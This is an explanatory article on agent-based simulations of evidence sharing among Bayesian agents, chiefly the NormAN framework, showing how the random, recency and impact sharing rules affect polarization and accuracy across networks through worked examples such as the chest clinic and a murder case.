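# Agent-based models of evidence sharing on networks: how the choice of what to share affects whether groups reach correct beliefs

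## What does an agent-based model of evidence exchange contain?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow stated rules and the group's behaviour results from their interaction. Researchers in philosophy, psychology, economics and sociology use such models to study how groups form beliefs. In a model of evidence sharing, the agents face a question that has a right answer. Each agent starts with few or no relevant facts, passes facts to the agents it is linked to, and revises its belief whenever it hears something new. After a number of rounds, the researcher compares the agents' beliefs with the truth, or with what all the evidence together supports.

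Juries, medical teams and research fields do something similar. In a simulation, researchers can easily list every fact that might come up and rerun the same deliberation with one habit changed, which nobody can do with a real jury. However, simulated agents are far simpler than people. Michelini and Šešelja (2026), in *Epistemology of Agent-Based Modeling*, sensibly treat agent-based models as "vehicles of argumentation". A simulation can show what follows if everyone shares evidence in a certain way, but other evidence is needed to show that people do share it that way.

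NormAN, short for Normative Argument Exchange across Networks, is a freely available framework for building such simulations. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts: a world in which the answer to a question is fixed, agents who hold beliefs about the answer, and a network through which the agents talk.

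### A world with a true answer

One of NormAN's ready-made worlds is a fictional chest clinic, where the question is whether a patient has lung cancer. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter invented the clinic in 1988 to show how a computer could reason about such a diagnosis. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table for each variable that gives its probability for every state of its direct causes. Smoking makes lung cancer and bronchitis more likely. Lung cancer makes an abnormal X-ray and breathlessness more likely, but so does tuberculosis, and bronchitis can also cause breathlessness.

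At the start of a run, the program fixes the answer, for example that the patient has cancer. It then draws each item of evidence (a fact that an agent could find and pass on) according to its probability given that answer. Since 98% of the clinic's cancer patients have an abnormal X-ray, the X-ray will nearly always be abnormal in these runs, but in one run out of fifty it will be clear, which is evidence against cancer. Because the evidence is drawn this way, the modeller does not decide how many good arguments each side has. Assaad and colleagues criticise some earlier models because the modeller chose which arguments they contained.

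### Agents that update by Bayes' rule

Each agent holds a degree of belief in the hypothesis, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule fixes how that number should change when evidence arrives, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

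The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the item is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes the item irrelevant. Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, describe an undecided agent, with a belief of 0.5, who learns an item with a likelihood ratio of 4. The item multiplies the agent's odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1, which raises the belief to 4/5, or 0.8. An equally strong item against the hypothesis, with a ratio of 1/4, would then return the belief to 0.5.

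MultiBUGS's *Asia*, a worked example for a statistics program, lists the chest clinic's probability tables. Averaging over the causes that the agents do not see gives these values:

| Finding | Probability with cancer | Probability without cancer | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient smokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| X-ray is abnormal | 0.98 | 0.06 | 16.4 | 0.02 |
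| Patient is breathless | 0.81 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 0.32 |

An agent's final belief depends on its starting belief as well as the evidence. Only 5.5% of the clinic's patients have lung cancer, so an agent who knows nothing about this patient starts with a belief of 0.055, or odds of about 0.058. The abnormal X-ray, by far the strongest piece of evidence, multiplies those odds by 16.4 and raises the agent's belief to 0.49. If the agent had started at 0.5, the same X-ray would have raised its belief to 0.94.

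Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent once the answer is fixed, and here they are not. Smoking also causes bronchitis, and bronchitis causes breathlessness, so breathlessness is weaker evidence of cancer in a smoker than in someone whose habits are unknown. For a breathless smoker with an abnormal X-ray, multiplication gives a 0.78 probability of cancer, while the full network, which accounts for these dependencies, gives 0.72. NormAN's agents avoid this error because each has a correct copy of the network and uses it to compute its belief from everything it has heard.

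The agents are also idealised in that they forget nothing and recognise any item they have met before, so they never count it twice. They therefore disagree only when they have different evidence, which is not true of people. Schöppl and Hahn (2024), in *Exploring Effects of Self-Censoring through Agent-Based Simulation*, defend the idealisation as a baseline, because a habit of communication that does damage even among perfect reasoners is a good candidate for a problem in real life.

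A round has two steps. First, an agent may look for a new item in the world, up to a fixed number of searches. Then it may send one item it holds to all its neighbours. The modeller sets how likely an agent is to search and to speak, and how far its belief must have moved from the starting point before it joins the discussion.

### Who can talk to whom

In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other, so a fact that one agent announces reaches the whole group at once, roughly as it would in a small committee meeting. A complete network of fifty agents has 1,225 links.

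A ring lattice is much sparser. The agents are arranged in a circle, and each is linked to the *k* nearest agents on either side, so it has 2*k* neighbours. With 50 agents and *k* = 2, there are 100 links, and a fact must be passed on at least 13 times to reach the agent on the opposite side. Assaad and Hahn used lattices of this kind because a single number, *k*, controls their density. At *k* = 0 no agents are linked, and at *k* = 24 each agent is linked to 48 of the other 49.

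The small-world network, which Watts and Strogatz described in 1998, starts from a ring lattice. With a fixed probability for each link, the program moves one end to a randomly chosen agent. Most of an agent's neighbours are still neighbours of each other, but the few moved links create shortcuts across the ring, so distances between agents are short. Many social and biological networks have this combination. Schöppl and Hahn's groups are small-world networks of 20 agents with a rewiring probability of 0.2.

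### The optimal posterior and the truth

A group's final beliefs can be judged against two targets. One is the truth, which is 1 if the patient has cancer and 0 if not. The other is the optimal posterior, the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would hold given all the evidence available in the simulated world. Hahn, Assaad and Burton (2024), in *Opinion Averaging versus Argument Exchange*, describe it as the best estimate that the agents could achieve, individually or collectively. Discussion can't be expected to improve on it, because it already takes all of that evidence into account.

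The optimal posterior can be far from the truth. Suppose a patient without cancer smokes, is breathless and has an abnormal X-ray, and these three findings from the table are the only evidence available. All three are accurate, yet the optimal posterior for cancer is still 0.72, which favors the wrong answer. NormAN draws each item separately, so all three findings would occur together in only about 1.2% of cancer-free worlds (0.48 × 0.06 × 0.41).

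Evidence can also be inconclusive. Assaad and Hahn built a world in which the hypothesis is true but five items support it and five equally strong ones oppose it. The optimal posterior there is 0.5, so an agent who has seen all the evidence is as undecided as one who has seen none. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) uses readings from instruments of known accuracy as evidence. These can also fail to reveal the truth, because even an accurate instrument is sometimes wrong.

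Even so, evidence points toward the truth on average. A finding is strong evidence of cancer because it turns up much more often in patients who have cancer than in those who don't. So, as Hahn and colleagues put it, it is unlikely but possible that a false claim will have more and stronger arguments behind it than the true one.

Distance from the optimal posterior measures how well the group pooled the available evidence. Distance from the truth also depends on which evidence happened to be drawn. In a single run, this chance variation can matter more than how well the group pooled its evidence, but it mostly averages out over many runs.

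### Measuring error and disagreement

An example with three doctors illustrates the measures. Each knows one fact about the breathless smoker with the abnormal X-ray. The doctor who knows only that the patient smokes assigns cancer a probability of 0.10. The one who knows only the X-ray result assigns it 0.49, and the one who knows only about the breathlessness assigns it 0.10. After they share what they know, all three assign it 0.72.

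Mean error is the typical distance of the agents' beliefs from a stated target. Schöppl and Hahn compute it by taking each agent's distance from the optimal posterior, squaring it, averaging the squares over the group and taking the square root:

mean error = √[ (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *p*ₒₚₜ)² ]

where *n* is the number of agents, *pᵢ* the belief of agent *i* and *p*ₒₚₜ the optimal posterior. For the doctors it is 0.53 before they talk and 0 afterwards. One can measure error against the truth in the same way by putting 1 or 0 in place of *p*ₒₚₜ.

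The Brier score, which forecasters use widely, is the squared distance between a belief and the truth. A belief of 0.8 in something true scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the same belief in something false scores 0.64. Lower scores are better. An undecided agent, with a belief of 0.5, always scores 0.25.

Polarization has the same formula as mean error, except that the target is the group's average belief. It runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.5, when half the group is certain of one side and half is certain of the other. The doctors start at 0.18 and end at 0.

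| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.10, 0.49, 0.10 | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 |
| Polarization | 0.18 | 0 |
| Mean error against the optimal posterior | 0.53 | 0 |
| Average Brier score if the patient has cancer | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Average Brier score if the patient does not | 0.09 | 0.52 |

By the last row, the doctors have moved from mild disagreement to complete agreement and have used all the evidence correctly. If this patient does not have cancer, they are also much further from the truth than when they started. They were still right to share their evidence, because 72% of the clinic's patients with these three findings have cancer, and the exchange cuts the doctors' average Brier score across all such patients from about 0.48 to 0.20.

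A group can also agree without having pooled its evidence. If all three doctors had known only about the smoking, polarization would have been 0 from the start, with everyone at 0.10 and an error of 0.62 against the optimal posterior. The Diversity Prediction Theorem, as Hahn and colleagues present it, states that the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the group's average belief plus the square of what is here called polarization. Zero polarization removes the second term but does not guarantee that the group's average belief is accurate.

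The measure of polarization does not distinguish two camps from an even scatter. Four agents at 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 score 0.2, and four at 0.22, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.78 score practically the same. The measure also misses an older sense of "polarization", which psychologists first used for the tendency of a discussion group to move further in the direction its members already leaned. The three doctors polarize in this sense, because each leaned slightly towards cancer relative to the base rate and together they end up giving cancer a higher probability than any of them did at the start. Their score on the measure still drops to zero.

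### Where the models came from

The earliest models contained no evidence. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that each agent repeatedly replace its belief with a weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs, and *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) traces research on social learning to that rule. In *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998), agents learn from experience instead. Each tries an action, sees what it and its neighbours gained, and chooses again. Hegselmann and Krause returned to averaging in 2002, but their agents average only opinions close enough to their own. In 2006 they added a true value, so opinions could be right or wrong. In Olsson's 2011 model, agents assert that a claim is true or false once they are confident enough, and they learn how far to trust one another. In *Differentiation without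 Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (Mäs and Flache, 2013), agents exchange the arguments themselves, but every argument counts as plus one or minus one, and the model has no correct answer. NormAN, in 2023, combined arguments of differing strength, Bayesian agents and a world that determines which arguments exist. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) uses NormAN as a reference point for comparing other models of argument.

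### One item at a time

NormAN's agents send at most one piece of evidence per round. If they could share all their evidence every round, everything anyone held would eventually reach every agent on a connected network, and perfect reasoners would all arrive at the same belief, leaving little to study. Assaad and Hahn think the restriction is realistic because nobody can tell all their neighbours everything they know about a complex topic, and it takes effort both to make arguments and to absorb them.

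Once there is a limit, a speaker who knows several things has to choose which to share. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient smokes and that the X-ray is clear. A colleague who hears only about the smoking raises their probability from 0.055 to 0.10, while one who hears only about the X-ray lowers it to about 0.001. Someone who heard both would be at 0.002, so the second colleague is nearly right and the first is too high by a factor of more than forty, although each heard a true and relevant fact from the same honest source. Whether the first colleague gets the other fact next time depends on whether the speaker chooses at random, by what it heard last, or by what best supports its own side. A speaker who always chooses the same item will never pass on the other one.

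## How do the random, recency and impact rules choose what to share?

Bayes' rule determines what an agent should believe after hearing an item, but not which of its own items it should share. Assaad and colleagues concede that rules of communication have no clear normative basis, although much of a model's behaviour depends on them. Version 1.0 of NormAN offers three rules, and the modeller picks one for the whole group. The rest of the procedure is the same under all three.

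### One round, step by step

Before the first round, each agent may receive a few items drawn at random from the evidence in the simulated world. Every round then goes like this:

1. Each agent may search for new evidence. It does so with a fixed probability, called its curiosity, as long as it has searches left. A search turns up one random item that the agent does not yet hold.
2. Once all agents have had their chance to search, each one in turn either speaks or stays silent. To speak, it must hold at least one item, its belief must have moved far enough from the prior (its belief before any evidence), and it must pass a random draw. The chance of passing the draw is called its chattiness.
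3. An agent that speaks picks one of its items by the sharing rule.
4. It sends that item to all its neighbours at once.
5. A neighbour that did not have the item adds it to its list and recomputes its belief from the whole list. A neighbour that already had it keeps the same belief.

An agent's belief therefore depends only on which items it holds, not on how often or in what order it heard them.

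In version 1.0, the choice of what to share depends only on the sender. Agents cannot see what their neighbours know, so they send many messages that contain nothing new for any recipient. A human speaker would often notice this and say something else. In *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models*, Assaad and colleagues add a small simulation of how the way people deploy arguments in a discussion, which they call dialectical considerations, affects which arguments spread.

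"Far enough from the prior" has an exact meaning. The modeller sets a conviction threshold *t* between 0 and 1, and an agent may speak only if its belief lies outside these bounds:

lower bound = prior − prior × *t*

upper bound = prior + (1 − prior) × *t*

When *t* = 0, an agent may speak if its belief differs at all from the prior, and when *t* = 1, no agent can speak.

When the prior is low, an intermediate threshold makes it much easier for an agent to qualify to argue against the hypothesis than for it. In the chest clinic, where the prior for lung cancer is 0.055, a threshold of 0.5 puts the bounds at about 0.03 and 0.53. An agent that knows only about the abnormal X-ray has a belief of 0.49, so it stays silent, even though this is the strongest evidence for cancer in the clinic. An agent that knows only that the patient does not smoke has a belief of 0.01 and may speak.

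Assaad and colleagues ran two sets of simulations, with these settings:

| Setting | What it controls | Runs on group shift | Runs comparing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Size of the group | 10, 50, 100 or 500 | 50 |
| Initial draws | Items each agent finds before the first round | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum draws | Limit on each agent's searches | 1 | 1 |
| Curiosity | Chance of searching in a round | 0 | 0 |
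| Chattiness | Chance of speaking in a round, if otherwise allowed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conviction threshold | Distance from the prior needed to speak | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sharing rule | Which item an agent sends | Random | Random, recency or impact |

With curiosity at 0, agents learn only from each other once the run has started, so the sharing rule matters more than it would if they could look everything up themselves. Schöppl and Hahn set chattiness to 1, which makes every agent speak in every round, and extended the program so that agents in the same group can follow different rules.

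### The random rule

Under the random rule, an agent picks an item to share from those it holds, each with equal probability. It keeps no record of what it has sent, so it may send the same item several times before sending another.

An agent with *n* items therefore takes *n* messages on average to send any particular one. To send all of them at least once, it needs on average

*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

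messages, which is 5.5 for three items and about 29 for ten. Much of that time goes on repeats, because once nine of the ten items are out, nine messages in ten repeat something. But every item has the same chance in every message, whatever the agent believes, so none can be held back indefinitely.

### The recency rule

For the recency rule, each agent keeps its items in the order in which it last met them:

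1. A new item goes to the top of the list.
2. If the agent hears an item it already holds, that item moves back to the top.
3. When the agent speaks, it sends the top item with probability 0.9.
4. Otherwise it sends one of its other items, each with equal chance.

Under the recency rule, repeating evidence changes what people talk about but not what they believe. Suppose a doctor learns that a patient smokes, then that the X-ray is abnormal, then that the patient is breathless. The doctor will most likely pass on the breathlessness. If a colleague then mentions the smoking again, the doctor's belief stays the same, but smoking is now the most recent evidence and will probably be what the doctor shares next.

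Sending an item does not change the sender's own list, so an agent that hears nothing for a while keeps sending its top item nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, it chooses evenly among the other items it knows. If it knows three items, each of the two lower ones has a 5% chance of being sent in each message. If it knows ten, each of the nine lower ones has about a 1.1% chance, and an item that stays below the top takes 90 messages on average to be sent.

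Assaad and colleagues based the recency rule loosely on Mäs and Flache's model, in which recent arguments also take precedence. Their written description is the better guide for rebuilding the rule, because their pseudo-code shows only the choice of the top item and omits the 10% branch, which matters a great deal.

### The impact rule

The impact rule has an agent send its best argument for whatever it currently believes. The agent scores each item by how far that item, taken alone, would move someone who started from the prior:

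impact of *E* = P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H*)

Here *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is the item. The agent then compares its belief with the prior. If its belief is higher, it counts as a supporter and sends the item with the highest score. If its belief is lower, it counts as an opponent and sends the item with the lowest (most negative) score. If the two are equal, it sends nothing.

A "supporter" may think the hypothesis is probably false, because the comparison is with the prior, not with 0.5. For example, a doctor who knows only that the patient smokes gives cancer a probability of 0.10. This is above the prior of 0.055, so the doctor argues for the cancer hypothesis despite thinking it is probably false.

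In the clinic, an abnormal X-ray scores +0.43, breathlessness +0.048 and smoking +0.045, so a doctor who knows all three will always send the X-ray. Among arguments on the same side, ranking by impact gives the same order as ranking by likelihood ratio, because with a fixed prior a higher ratio always means a higher belief. The prior does affect the size of the scores. A clear X-ray divides the odds of cancer by 47, while an abnormal one multiplies them by only 16, yet the clear X-ray scores just −0.054 because a belief of 0.055 can fall by at most 0.055. This doesn't affect which item is shared, since the rule never compares arguments for cancer with arguments against it.

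Assaad and Hahn designed the impact rule to reflect the idea that speakers try to say what is most relevant. Speakers cannot say everything, so leading with their best argument is sensible and involves no lying or bad faith. But under this rule, an agent that has made its best argument does not move on to its second-best. It changes its message only if it learns of a stronger item for its side or changes sides. An agent that already knows all the evidence can do neither, so it sends the same item for the rest of the run, and the others can learn nothing else from it.

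### Ann and Bob

A small invented example, worked out by hand rather than taken from a NormAN run, shows how far apart the three rules can be. Ann and Bob both start with a prior of 0.5. The world contains three items of evidence, independent of one another once the answer is fixed:

| Item | Likelihood ratio | Belief if it is the only item known | Impact | Who holds it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
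| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.30 | Ann |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | Bob |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.17 | −0.33 | Bob, who found it after item 2 |

All three together multiply the odds by 4 × 3 × 1/5 = 2.4, so the optimal posterior is 2.4/3.4, or 0.706. Neither Ann nor Bob searches for more evidence. Both speak at the same time in every round, and the conviction threshold is 0.

Under the impact rule, the conversation is over after one exchange:

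| Round | Ann holds | Ann's belief | Ann sends | Bob holds | Bob's belief | Bob sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 2, 3 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.444 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.706 | 1 |
| 3 and later | 1, 3 | 0.444 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.706 | 1 |

In the first round Ann argues for the hypothesis and Bob against it. Each persuades the other, so they swap sides. Ann now argues against the hypothesis with the item Bob gave her, and Bob argues for it with the item Ann gave him. Each message repeats something the listener already knows, so nothing changes after that.

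Bob has reached the optimal posterior of 0.706, but Ann hasn't, because she lacks item 2. Bob never sends it to her because item 1 supports his current side slightly more strongly, so he sends item 1 every time. Ann is worse off than before they spoke, having moved from 0.8, which was fairly close to 0.706, to 0.444, which is on the wrong side of the prior. If item 2 had a ratio of 4.5 instead of 3, Bob would have sent it in the second round and both would have finished at 0.78.

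Speaking at the same moment is a simplification. In NormAN's own procedure, agents speak one after another, and a listener updates before its own turn comes. Under the impact rule, this alone can change where the two end up:

| Who speaks first | Ann's final belief | Bob's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.444 | 0.706 |
| Ann | 0.800 | 0.706 |
| Bob | 0.444 | 0.375 |

If Ann goes first, her item persuades Bob before he has shared anything, and he repeats it back to her, so she never hears of items 2 or 3. If Bob goes first, item 3 persuades Ann, she repeats it back to him, and he never hears of item 1. In this second case, both end up doubting a hypothesis that the evidence as a whole supports.

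If Ann and Bob again speak at the same moment, but under the random rule, Ann first sends item 1, the only one she has, and Bob sends item 2 or item 3 with equal chance. Bob then holds all three items. In each later round he has a one-in-three chance of sending the item Ann still lacks, so it takes three more rounds on average. Ann therefore has all the evidence after four rounds on average, and both are at 0.706.

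Under the recency rule, Bob most likely starts by sharing item 3, which he found last. Ann's item 1 then goes to the top of his list, and his item 3 goes to the top of hers. In the next round, each most likely sends the other's item back, so items 1 and 3 go back and forth. Item 2 never reaches the top of Bob's list because Ann does not have it to send. Bob can only send it through the 10% branch, where it is one of two equally likely items, so its chance is 5% per round and the average wait is 20 rounds. In about 36% of cases, Bob would still not have sent item 2 after 20 rounds, compared with about 0.03% under the random rule.

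The recency rule shares all the evidence here only because it is partly random. Without the 10% branch, item 2 would never be shared, and Ann would stay at 0.444, as she does under the impact rule.

### Facts that matter only in combination

Items 1, 2 and 3 each have a fixed strength, whatever else an agent knows. In a Bayesian network, an item's strength often depends on what else the agent knows. Because the impact rule scores each item alone, its scores can then be a poor guide to what is worth sharing.

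In the chest clinic, one possible fact is that the patient has recently visited Asia. On its own, the visit raises the risk of tuberculosis from 1% to 5% and leaves the probability of lung cancer at 0.055, so its impact is zero. But tuberculosis could also explain an abnormal X-ray, so someone who knows about the X-ray should lower their probability of cancer from 0.49 to 0.37 when they hear of the visit. The visit is useful to exactly those listeners who know about the X-ray, yet a speaker following the impact rule will instead share any finding that supports their side even slightly.

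A diagnosis of tuberculosis also has an impact of zero, but it fully accounts for the X-ray, so it should bring the same listener from 0.49 back to 0.055. Suppose an agent knows that the patient smokes, has tuberculosis and has an abnormal X-ray. Its belief in cancer is 0.10, entirely because of the smoking. That makes it a supporter, so it broadcasts its highest-scoring item, the X-ray, even though it knows about the tuberculosis that makes the X-ray worthless as evidence for cancer. The belief of a neighbour with no other information then rises to 0.49, nearly five times the sender's. Under the random rule, the same agent would mention the tuberculosis in one message out of three.

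If the agent knows only about the tuberculosis and the X-ray, its belief is exactly the prior and it should share nothing. But NormAN estimates probabilities by random sampling, so the computed belief may be slightly too high or too low. With a conviction threshold of 0, a slight overestimate makes the agent a supporter and it sends the X-ray, while a slight underestimate makes it an opponent and it sends the tuberculosis, the lower-scoring of its two items. Assaad and colleagues offer two remedies. Averaging repeated estimates makes the error smaller. Reusing the same random numbers for every calculation ensures that agents with the same evidence hold the same belief, but leaves them all with the same error.

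## Which of the three rules brings a group to the best-supported belief?

The random and recency rules eventually bring every agent on a connected network to the optimal posterior. The impact rule often doesn't, and it can leave agents further from it than they were before sharing began. How far away they end up depends on the evidence and on how many neighbours each agent has.

### Fifty agents discuss a murder case

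Assaad and colleagues made the first comparison in a world called Vole, named after the accused man in Agatha Christie's play *Witness for the Prosecution*. The agents judge whether he is guilty. Three of the seven items of evidence count towards guilt: a maid's testimony that he was at the scene, blood that matches the victim's, and a witness's report that he confessed. The other four count towards innocence: his alibi, blood that matches his own, a scar, and letters that point to a lover.

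The fifty agents are on a complete network, so everyone hears every message. Each starts with one item, and the prior probability of guilt is about 0.3. In each round, an agent speaks with a probability of one half. Assaad and colleagues show one representative run for each rule:

| Rule | What happens to beliefs | How often agents mention each item |
|---|---|---|
| Random | They converge | About equally often |
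| Recency | They converge, but later | In waves, with each item rising and falling |
| Impact | They stay scattered | Each side repeats one favourite, and the other items drop out |

The waves come from how the recency rule orders an agent's list. On a complete network, each message puts its item at the top of everyone else's list, so the next speaker repeats that item nine times out of ten. A topic therefore lasts about ten messages before a speaker picks another item.

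This repetition also explains the delay. At first, about seven agents hold each item. A rough calculation from the rules suggests that the group needs about 95 messages before all seven items have been shared under the random rule, and about 780 under the recency rule. With about 25 speakers per round, that is roughly 4 rounds compared with 31. Under both rules, the group spends about half of that time waiting for the last item, because few agents hold it and they have more and more other items to share.

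Assaad and colleagues attribute the scatter under the impact rule to agents with like-minded neighbours, who are unlikely to hear anything that changes their minds. This explanation makes sense on a sparse network, but on a complete network every agent hears the same messages. Two agents can end up with different evidence there only if at least one never announced the item it started with. Since everyone knows the two favourites, at most five items can remain private, so the fifty agents can hold at most six different sets of evidence.

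Agents keep their starting items to themselves because they speak one after another. The first speaker's item reaches everyone before the second speaker chooses what to say. If that item is strong, many agents will prefer it to their own and repeat it. If all agents spoke at once in the first round, each would have only one item to send, and nearly all the evidence would probably be shared in that round.

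Assaad and colleagues also ran the three rules on a small-world network. The random and recency runs still converged, but more slowly, and beliefs in the impact run ended up more scattered than before. These are single runs in one world, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### Ten items and six levels of conclusiveness

Assaad and Hahn tested the rules much more systematically. They again used 50 agents, but on ring lattices ranging from no links to 48 neighbours each. They gave ten items of evidence to ten randomly chosen agents, one each, and the other forty started with none. No agent could search for more. All agents started from a prior of 0.5, and the hypothesis was always true.

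In the baseline world, the five items on each side cancel out, so the optimal posterior is 0.5. The items differ in strength. The strongest item in favour would by itself raise an undecided agent's belief to 0.9, and the strongest against would lower it to 0.1. Assaad and Hahn built five worlds with more conclusive evidence, with optimal posteriors of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, by adding the same amount to every likelihood ratio.

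Adding the same amount to every ratio mainly weakens the evidence against the hypothesis. For example, adding 0.1 to a ratio of 9 moves the belief an agent would form from that item alone from 0.900 to 0.901, while adding 0.1 to a ratio of 1/9 moves it from 0.10 to 0.17. So in the most conclusive world, the agents have few strong arguments against the hypothesis to disagree about.

Assaad and Hahn ran each combination of rule, world and network 100 times and let the agents talk until their beliefs settled, which always happened within 1,000 rounds. Under the random and recency rules, every agent reached the optimal posterior in every run, as long as the network was connected. The impact rule gave very different results at the two extremes:

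| | Balanced evidence, 2 neighbours each | Conclusive evidence, 48 neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal posterior | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Polarization under random or recency | 0 | 0 |
| Polarization under impact | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Gap between highest and lowest belief under impact | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A gap of 0.9 means that one agent might give the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, although all the evidence together supports neither side. In a run with an optimal posterior of 0.8 and four neighbours per agent, final beliefs were spread over much of the range from 0 to 1. The agents don't usually form two extreme camps, which Assaad and Hahn consider more realistic than the results of models in which agents learn whom to trust. In those models, groups often split into two camps that are each certain.

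The published results are about polarization, but they also put a lower bound on error. By the Diversity Prediction Theorem, a group's mean error against any target is at least as large as its polarization, so a polarization of 0.32 implies a mean error of at least 0.32 against the optimal posterior.

In the balanced world, before any agent shares evidence, forty agents are at 0.5 and the other ten are at most 0.4 away from it. Polarization is therefore below 0.18, and so is mean error, because the optimal posterior is also 0.5. When each agent has two neighbours, sharing under the impact rule at least nearly doubles both figures, so the group would do better if no one shared anything.

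The balanced world is unusual because an agent without evidence already holds the optimal belief. In the most conclusive world, the forty agents without evidence start 0.49 away from the optimal posterior, which gives the group an initial mean error of at least 0.43. After impact sharing on the densest network, all beliefs lie in a narrow band around the optimal posterior, and the error is below 0.09. Impact sharing therefore does nearly as well as random sharing in this world, although it does harm in the balanced one.

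Scatter in beliefs also makes the group less accurate when measured against the truth. If the average belief in the balanced world stays at 0.5 and polarization is 0.32, the average Brier score is about 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a group that has pooled all its evidence and is rightly undecided.

Assaad and Hahn first ran the simulations with the hypothesis fixed as true and the same ten items in every run, so the agents' probabilities did not match how often things actually happened in their world. Because this mismatch could have affected the results, they repeated all the simulations with agents whose probabilities did match, and found the same pattern.

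### Why the random and recency rules get everything across

Take any two linked agents, one of which holds an item that the other lacks. Let *c* be the chance that the first agent speaks in a given round and *N* the number of items in the world. Under the random rule, it sends that item with a probability of at least *c*/*N* per round, because it can't hold more than *N* items. So

chance that the item has not crossed the link after *t* rounds ≤ (1 − *c*/*N*)ᵗ

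This shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. With ten items and an agent that speaks in every round, it is at most 35% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50. Once the item reaches the second agent, that agent can pass it on in the same way, and on a connected network a path links every pair of agents. With unlimited time, every item therefore reaches everyone, and all agents arrive at the optimal posterior if together they started with all the available evidence.

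The same argument works for the recency rule, but the guaranteed chance of sending an item is much smaller. In the worst case, an item stuck below the top of a ten-item list has a 1.1% chance of going out in each message. The chance that the agent has never sent it is still 57% after 50 messages and falls to about 1 in 70,000 after 1,000. But the agent will probably pass on a newly arrived item straight away, so fresh evidence can cross a network quickly until other messages push it down the list.

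Both arguments assume that an agent with evidence always has some chance of speaking. This may not hold in the balanced world, where an agent that has learned all ten items returns to its prior of exactly 0.5. Under NormAN's usual condition, an agent whose belief equals its prior stays silent. On a sparse network, a few silent agents could keep evidence from reaching the others. Assaad and Hahn still found convergence in every run, perhaps because small errors in the computed beliefs kept such agents talking.

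Under these two rules, the conclusiveness of the evidence determines only what the agents finally agree on.

### When impact sharers stop learning from each other

Under the impact rule, an agent may have no chance at all of sending some of its items. Suppose that nobody can search any more and the conviction threshold is 0. Call the item that an agent would send now its favourite. An agent whose belief equals its prior has no favourite. The stopping condition is then:

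**Exchange has ended for good if, and only if, every agent's favourite is already known to all of that agent's neighbours.**

If the condition holds, agents receive only items they already have. No agent therefore changes its belief, switches sides or finds a better argument, so each keeps sending the same item. If the condition fails anywhere, some agent will eventually send its favourite item to a neighbour that lacks it.

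Under the random rule, exchange ends only when neighbours hold exactly the same items. Between two neighbouring impact sharers, it can end once each holds the other's favourite item, so they need at most two items in common. In a world with ten items, they can still differ on many of the others and therefore disagree.

A small invented example with four agents in a line shows how this happens. Each agent can talk only to its immediate neighbors, and all four speak at the same time in each round. The prior is 0.5, and there are four independent items of evidence. A and B support the hypothesis, with likelihood ratios of 9 and 3, and C and D oppose it, with ratios of 1/8 and 1/3. Together they multiply the odds by 1.125, so the optimal posterior is 0.53.

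| Agent | Starts with | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B (0.96) | A, B (0.96) | A, B (0.96) |
| 2 | B | A, B, D (0.90) | A, B, C, D (0.53) | A, B, C, D (0.53) |
| 3 | D | B, C, D (0.11) | A, B, C, D (0.53) | A, B, C, D (0.53) |
| 4 | C | C, D (0.04) | C, D (0.04) | A, C, D (0.27) |

After two rounds, agents 2 and 3 know every argument. Both now very slightly favour the hypothesis, so both send A, their strongest argument for it. A is new to agent 4, whose belief rises to 0.27. Agent 1 already knows A, so it stays almost certain of a claim that the evidence barely supports. Its neighbour, agent 2, knows both arguments against the claim but will never send them. For a similar reason, agent 4 never receives B.

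In Assaad and Hahn's simulations, agents avoid no one and accept every item they hear, but they still end up with different beliefs because of what their neighbours leave out. Assaad and Hahn stress that this differs from most explanations of polarization, in which people shut themselves into echo chambers or discount what the other side says.

The example also helps explain why links and conclusive evidence reduce the scatter. Agent 1 has a single neighbour, so it learns nothing more once it knows that neighbour's favourite. With 48 neighbours, it would probably hear several different favourites, especially early on, when many agents have only one item to share. The missing items matter most when they are strong and point the other way. If C and D were weak, agent 1 would still lack them, but its belief would be close to the optimal posterior.

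### Is it reasonable to share only your best argument?

Assaad and Hahn think that sharing only some of one's evidence can be rational. Making arguments and listening to them both take effort, so picking out the most valuable evidence may, they say, be sensible in many contexts. Their agents never lie, forget or discount what they hear, which makes them at least more rational than the agents in most earlier models of polarization. But Assaad and Hahn concede that if rational agents should always share all their information, then their simulations don't show polarization among fully rational agents.

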